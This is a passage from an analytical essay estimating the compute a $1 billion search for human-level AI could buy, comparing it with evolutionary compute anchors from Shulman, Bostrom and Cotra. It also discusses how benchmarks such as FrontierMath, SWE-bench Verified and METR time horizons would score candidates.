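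## What a search for human-level AI would cost and how it would be scored

Candidate designs cost money to train and test, whether they come from a language model or from random changes. A budget of $1 billion limits how many candidates a search can try and how large they can be. The search also needs a score that rises as candidates get closer to human-level AI, and nobody has a good one.

### What $1 billion buys

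Suppose that the search rents H100s, NVIDIA chips that laboratories have used widely for training since 2023, at $2 per chip-hour. The budget pays for 500 million hours, or about 57,000 chips running for a year. A well-run training job gets about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations (additions and multiplications) per second out of an H100, roughly 40% of its advertised maximum. The total is

$$\frac{10^9}{2} \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ operations}.$$

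Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and training Grok 4 about $5 \times 10^{26}$. The budget would cover 36 training runs the size of GPT-4's but only one the size of Grok 4's, with some money left over.

The price of $2 is now a little optimistic. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected newer chips to lower it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October 2026 prices of $2.74 for completed rentals and a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised ones.

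| Dollars per H100-hour | Kind of price | Operations for $1 billion, in units of 10²⁶ | Trainings of GPT-4's size | Trainings of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 | 8.5 | 42 | 1.7 |
| 2.00 | Round figure used here | 7.2 | 36 | 1.4 |
| 2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | 6.1 | 31 | 1.2 |
| 2.74 | Completed rentals, October 2026 | 5.3 | 26 | 1.1 |
| 3.53 | Median advertised price, October 2026 | 4.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

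List prices vary far more than this. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a range of $1.99 to $12.29 an hour, depending on the provider and terms. A buyer who wanted 57,000 chips at once would also have trouble finding them. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. But newer chips do more work per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026, about 30% more than the H100, and the B200's peak speed is a little over twice the H100's. Together, these corrections might change the total by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in this section.

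Even so, the budget is far more than the classic searches would cost. One of the Google team's evolutionary searches in 2017 used about $9 \times 10^{19}$ operations, so $1 billion would pay for eight million of them. At the speed assumed above, repeating that search would take 63 H100-hours and cost about $125. The true cost would be higher, because tiny networks don't fully use such a fast chip. But looking for Ofer's lucky run directly is now affordable, at least on small images. At this rate, the 299 runs that could show the chance of an exceptional result is at most 1% would cost about $37,000.

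### Many small candidates or a few large ones

The same total computation can train a few large candidates or many small ones. A common rule of thumb for transformers is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, and that about 20 tokens per weight makes good use of the computation. A model with $N$ weights then needs about $6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$ operations, so a model one-tenth the size needs one-hundredth of the computation.

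| Candidates | Operations for each | Cost of each, in dollars | Weights in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 1 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| 36 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 28 million | 410 billion |
| 1,000 | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 1 million | 77 billion |
| 20,000 | $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 50,000 | 17 billion |
| 1 million | $7.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 1,000 | 2.4 billion |
| 1 billion | $7.2 \times 10^{17}$ | 1 | 77 million |

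A search with 20,000 candidates, like the large searches of 2017 and 2018, could give each candidate about 1/550 of the compute used to train GPT-4. With the billion draws in the earlier rarity calculation, each candidate would get one dollar, enough to train a network smaller than the one in the NanoGPT speedrun. If human-level AI needs a training run of Grok 4's size even with the right architecture, the budget would cover only one candidate.

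The obvious compromise is a tournament, like the early stopping that Li and Talwalkar used for random search. Suppose the search trains 16,384 candidates briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those from scratch with four times the computation each, and repeats this until one is left. This takes eight rounds of about $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations each. A candidate in the first round gets only $5.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, but the finalist gets all the operations in the last round, about four and a half times as many as GPT-4's training used.

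The tournament can find the right design only if early scores predict later ones, and in tests by Zhao and colleagues, small models poorly predicted which of the good changes would be best in larger ones. Suppose a design looks no better than the others until it gets at least $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Only 16 of the 16,384 candidates reach that level, so the design's chance of getting there is about 1 in 1,000. The search would almost certainly discard the kind of design that Ofer's scenario depends on, which shows no sign of its quality at small sizes.

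A $100 million tournament of the same form would train its finalist with $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a little under half the number used to train GPT-4. For the larger search to produce a surprise because of its size alone, the design's advantage would have to appear between that number of operations and ten times as many, which is possible but a narrow range.

### Evolution as a very long search

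Clune argues for automated search partly on the grounds that natural evolution produced human-level intelligence. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computation it would take to repeat that evolutionary search.

The calculation covers only the period since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. Much of evolution before then may have concerned the chemistry of cells, which a computer on mains electricity doesn't need.

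1. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive today. Giving each the $10^5$ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, makes $10^{24}$ neurons.
2. Multiplying by ten allows for all other animals and makes $10^{25}$. Humans hardly matter here, because before farming they had fewer than $10^{18}$ neurons among them.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of the neuron's life. An electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million, and a more detailed one up to 10,000 times more again. Models that treat groups of neurons together could take 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the simple one.
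4. Running a billion years of this in a single year requires a machine a billion times faster.

With the simple neuron, the machine would need a speed of

$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37} \text{ operations per second}$$

for a whole year. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, although the figures above imply a lower end nearer $10^{34}$. A year has about 32 million seconds, so their range amounts to between $3 \times 10^{38}$ and $3 \times 10^{51}$ operations in total.

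The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed $10^{16}$ operations per second, and ordinary computers were improving tenfold about every 6.7 years. Another century at that rate would raise the supercomputer's figure to almost exactly $10^{31}$, the bottom of the range, although they concluded that a century would not be enough to close the gap.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. The report forecasts when AI will become transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, the report treats computation as the main bottleneck, so the forecast depends on how much computation a transformative model needs and when somebody will be able to afford it. Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses at the amount needed, which she called biological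 anchors.

Her evolution anchor is the amount of computation that all animal brains have performed over evolutionary history. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that it counts only nematodes (tiny worms) and treats all other animals as negligible. Her median was about $10^{41}$ operations. (Astral Codex Ten gives $10^{45}$, which doesn't match other accounts of the report.) Spread over a billion years, $10^{41}$ operations come to about $3 \times 10^{24}$ per second for all brains on Earth combined, roughly 3,000 times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom's simple neurons would need. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much computation a neuron does.

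A later critical review lowered the figure to $2 \times 10^{40}$ and called that an upper bound. Cotra expected better algorithms to cut the requirement by about five orders of magnitude, to $10^{36}$, before the end of the century.

| Estimate | Operations | How many times the $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, lowest | $3 \times 10^{38}$ | $4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, highest | $3 \times 10^{51}$ | $4 \times 10^{24}$ |
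| Cotra, median for 2020 | $10^{41}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Later upper bound | $2 \times 10^{40}$ | $3 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Cotra, with all expected improvements | $10^{36}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{9}$ |

On any of these estimates, a billion-dollar search that simply imitated evolution would get almost nowhere.

### How the forecast changed

Most later revisions concern Cotra's overall forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that the original forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022, Cotra had moved her estimate to around 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which made the median about ten years earlier, at 2043.

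The largest correction was to how fast algorithms improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox checked the forecasts against Epoch AI data in 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the data showed a factor of three. Including higher spending and cheaper chips, effective computation had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. With the new numbers, Davidson's model put AGI in 2030.

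Cotra's slower rate came mainly from a study of image networks. In that study, EfficientNet's baseline, a 2019 network designed by an architecture search, needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 network to reach the same accuracy. Progress on this old, easy task turned out to be a poor guide to progress on the hardest ones, where more improvements were still available. Cotra had warned that she had done little research on this part of the model.

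The faster rate, a threefold improvement every year, describes the training of kinds of network that already work, so it may not apply to the evolution anchor. Nobody has measured how fast methods for evolving intelligence from scratch improve, and Cotra gave the evolution anchor a separate, limited allowance for progress. For a fixed budget of $1 billion, a threefold improvement every year would close a gap of $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ in about 30 years, while a 1.3-fold improvement would take 124.

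### The planets where evolution failed

All the estimates so far assume that one rerun of evolution would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that we can infer this from the fact that humans exist. They compare two possibilities. In one, simple improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life evolve it. In the other, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one living planet in $10^{1000}$ reaches human intelligence, by luck.

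People would see the same thing either way. Anybody who can ask the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, however many others failed. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence comes only from cases that allow somebody to observe it. If a fraction $f$ of planets succeed and one history costs $E$ operations, the expected cost of repeating evolution until it works is

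$$\frac{E}{f}.$$

With Cotra's $10^{41}$ and a success rate of one planet in a million, the bill rises to $10^{47}$.

How much this should worry anyone depends on an unsettled question about probability. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. There would be far more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so people who accept the assumption have reason to believe that it does almost before looking at any evidence. Under the main alternatives, the conclusion depends on details of the evolutionary record, such as how long each step took and whether unrelated animals evolved similar abilities. Shulman and Bostrom find that these details rule out many particular ways in which intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, but not the general possibility. They still think the argument from evolution should make people somewhat more confident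 that human-level AI is feasible.

The two possibilities match the two sides of the earlier dilemma over fragile designs. Ofer needs something in between, and natural history doesn't show whether it exists.

### Waste, and a world that evolution got for free

Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, so an engineer could probably produce it without repeating much of the evolutionary process. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste in that process.

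- Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so natural selection often works against them.
- In a very dangerous environment, animals die before learning can pay off.
- Much of selection goes into contests such as the one between parasites and immune systems.
- Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use what one mutation reveals about similar ones.
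- It gets stuck at local optima that a person would notice and get around, for instance with a series of gradually harder tests.

They could not estimate how large these savings would be, and said they might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Starting from Cotra's $10^{41}$, the billion-dollar search needs to save a little over 14 orders of magnitude. Saving 5 or 10 would leave it far short, and saving 25 would make it cheap.

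The opposite objection is that the estimates are too low because they count only brains. Animals also needed bodies, food, predators and weather, which the real world supplied. A computer would have to simulate whatever part of this the search needs, and no conceivable computer could simulate it down to the atoms. Shulman and Bostrom think it is far too pessimistic to assume that much detail is needed, because an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They also suggest that a short test might reveal an animal's competence with much less computation than simulating its brain for a lifetime.

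I find no way to settle this from the biology alone, and neither side has tried a search large enough to tell.

### Ten trainings, or twelve orders of magnitude

In the online discussion of Cotra's report, Byrnes made a far smaller guess. He thought 10 to 100 full trainings might be enough to find the right settings for a human-level learning algorithm, because he expects people to write the algorithm itself. He compares each training to one human lifetime of learning. If the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, a common middle estimate, then it performs $10^{24}$ operations in 32 years. A hundred such lifetimes would take $10^{26}$ operations and cost about $140 million at the prices above. Cotra had given a weight of only 5% to her anchor based on a single lifetime.

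Training runs at the scale of current models would cost more. Running 10 to 100 of them would cost $280 million to $2.8 billion at GPT-4's size and $7 billion to $69 billion at Grok 4's. The $1 billion search would therefore be enough under the most optimistic versions of this guess, but it is 14 orders of magnitude short of Cotra's evolution anchor. Most of that difference comes from how much people are assumed to have designed before the search begins.

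Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, explored the middle of this range by asking what people could build if they suddenly had 12 orders of magnitude more computation than in 2020. He thought it would probably be enough for transformative AI, and one of his examples was an artificial evolution of this kind. GPT-3 had taken about $10^{23}$ operations, so he was imagining about $10^{35}$. The $1 billion budget covers nearly four of those 12 orders. Buying the rest at $2 an hour would cost more than a thousand times the world's yearly output. Even then, the search would have only a millionth of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor, so artificial evolution would still have to be much more efficient than natural evolution.

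### A score for general ability

A search improves whatever its score measures. For image networks, the score was the share of photographs a network labelled correctly, which was roughly what the researchers wanted. For human-level AI, they would need a test of general ability that uses little enough compute to run on every candidate, is hard to pass without that ability, and gives useful information about candidates that are still far from the goal.

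Many good tests would be too expensive to give to every candidate. Suppose each of 20,000 candidates has to attempt 100 projects, and each project uses a machine with eight H100s for a week. Testing would cost about $270,000 per candidate, more than five times what the search spends on training it, and $5.4 billion in total. Testing only the last 64 candidates in the tournament would cost $17 million, but the search would need some other score to choose those 64.

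Hard tests also provide little information about weak candidates. *FrontierMath* is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and its hardest tier has 43 problems in the corrected version of June 2026. A candidate that solves 1% of such problems on average would score zero on all 43 about 65% of the time. One that solves 2% would still score zero 42% of the time. The search would need to test each candidate on roughly 2,300 problems to distinguish them reliably. Early in a search, when most candidates are poor, nearly all of them would score zero, and the search would have no basis for choosing among them.

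A test stops being useful once the best models score near the top. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on this tier was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. The test had been useful for 14 months, only slightly longer than the year of computing that the $1 billion pays for. Nobody considers a model human-level just because it can solve these problems.

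*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) described an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A few wrong answers do little harm when people compare five models, but a search that compares thousands will favor any candidate that happens to match the wrong answers.

*SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, had a worse version of this fault. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set, so a programmer who solved everything correctly might score around 84%. To score much higher, a model has to guess or remember what the faulty tests expect. The audit also found that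 leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a search that selected for scores above that level would be selecting for familiarity with the test.

METR's time horizons come closer to measuring general ability, though most of the tasks involve software. A model's horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The measure works for both weak and strong models because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. METR (2026) estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond that. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters cited by Astral Codex Ten, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could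 seriously speed up its own improvement. Measuring horizons that long would require finding many month-long tasks, paying skilled people to do them for comparison, and waiting while each candidate attempts them.

Text prediction has none of these problems. It takes seconds to measure, it distinguishes good small models from bad ones, and researchers can always collect new text that no candidate has seen. But researchers want designs that do well on actual tasks, and a design can predict text well but do badly on those tasks, as happened with sigmoid attention. A search for human-level AI would probably have to use prediction at first and harder tests later, and the first stage might discard designs that would have done well on the later tests.

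Shulman and Bostrom's series of gradually harder intelligence tests would have the same structure. Many of the savings they hoped for come from selecting for intelligence directly, which evolution never did, so someone has to write the tests. Clune's idea of letting the search generate its own environments would reduce this work. But a program that generates tasks needs a criterion for which tasks are worth learning, and in POET people supplied that too.
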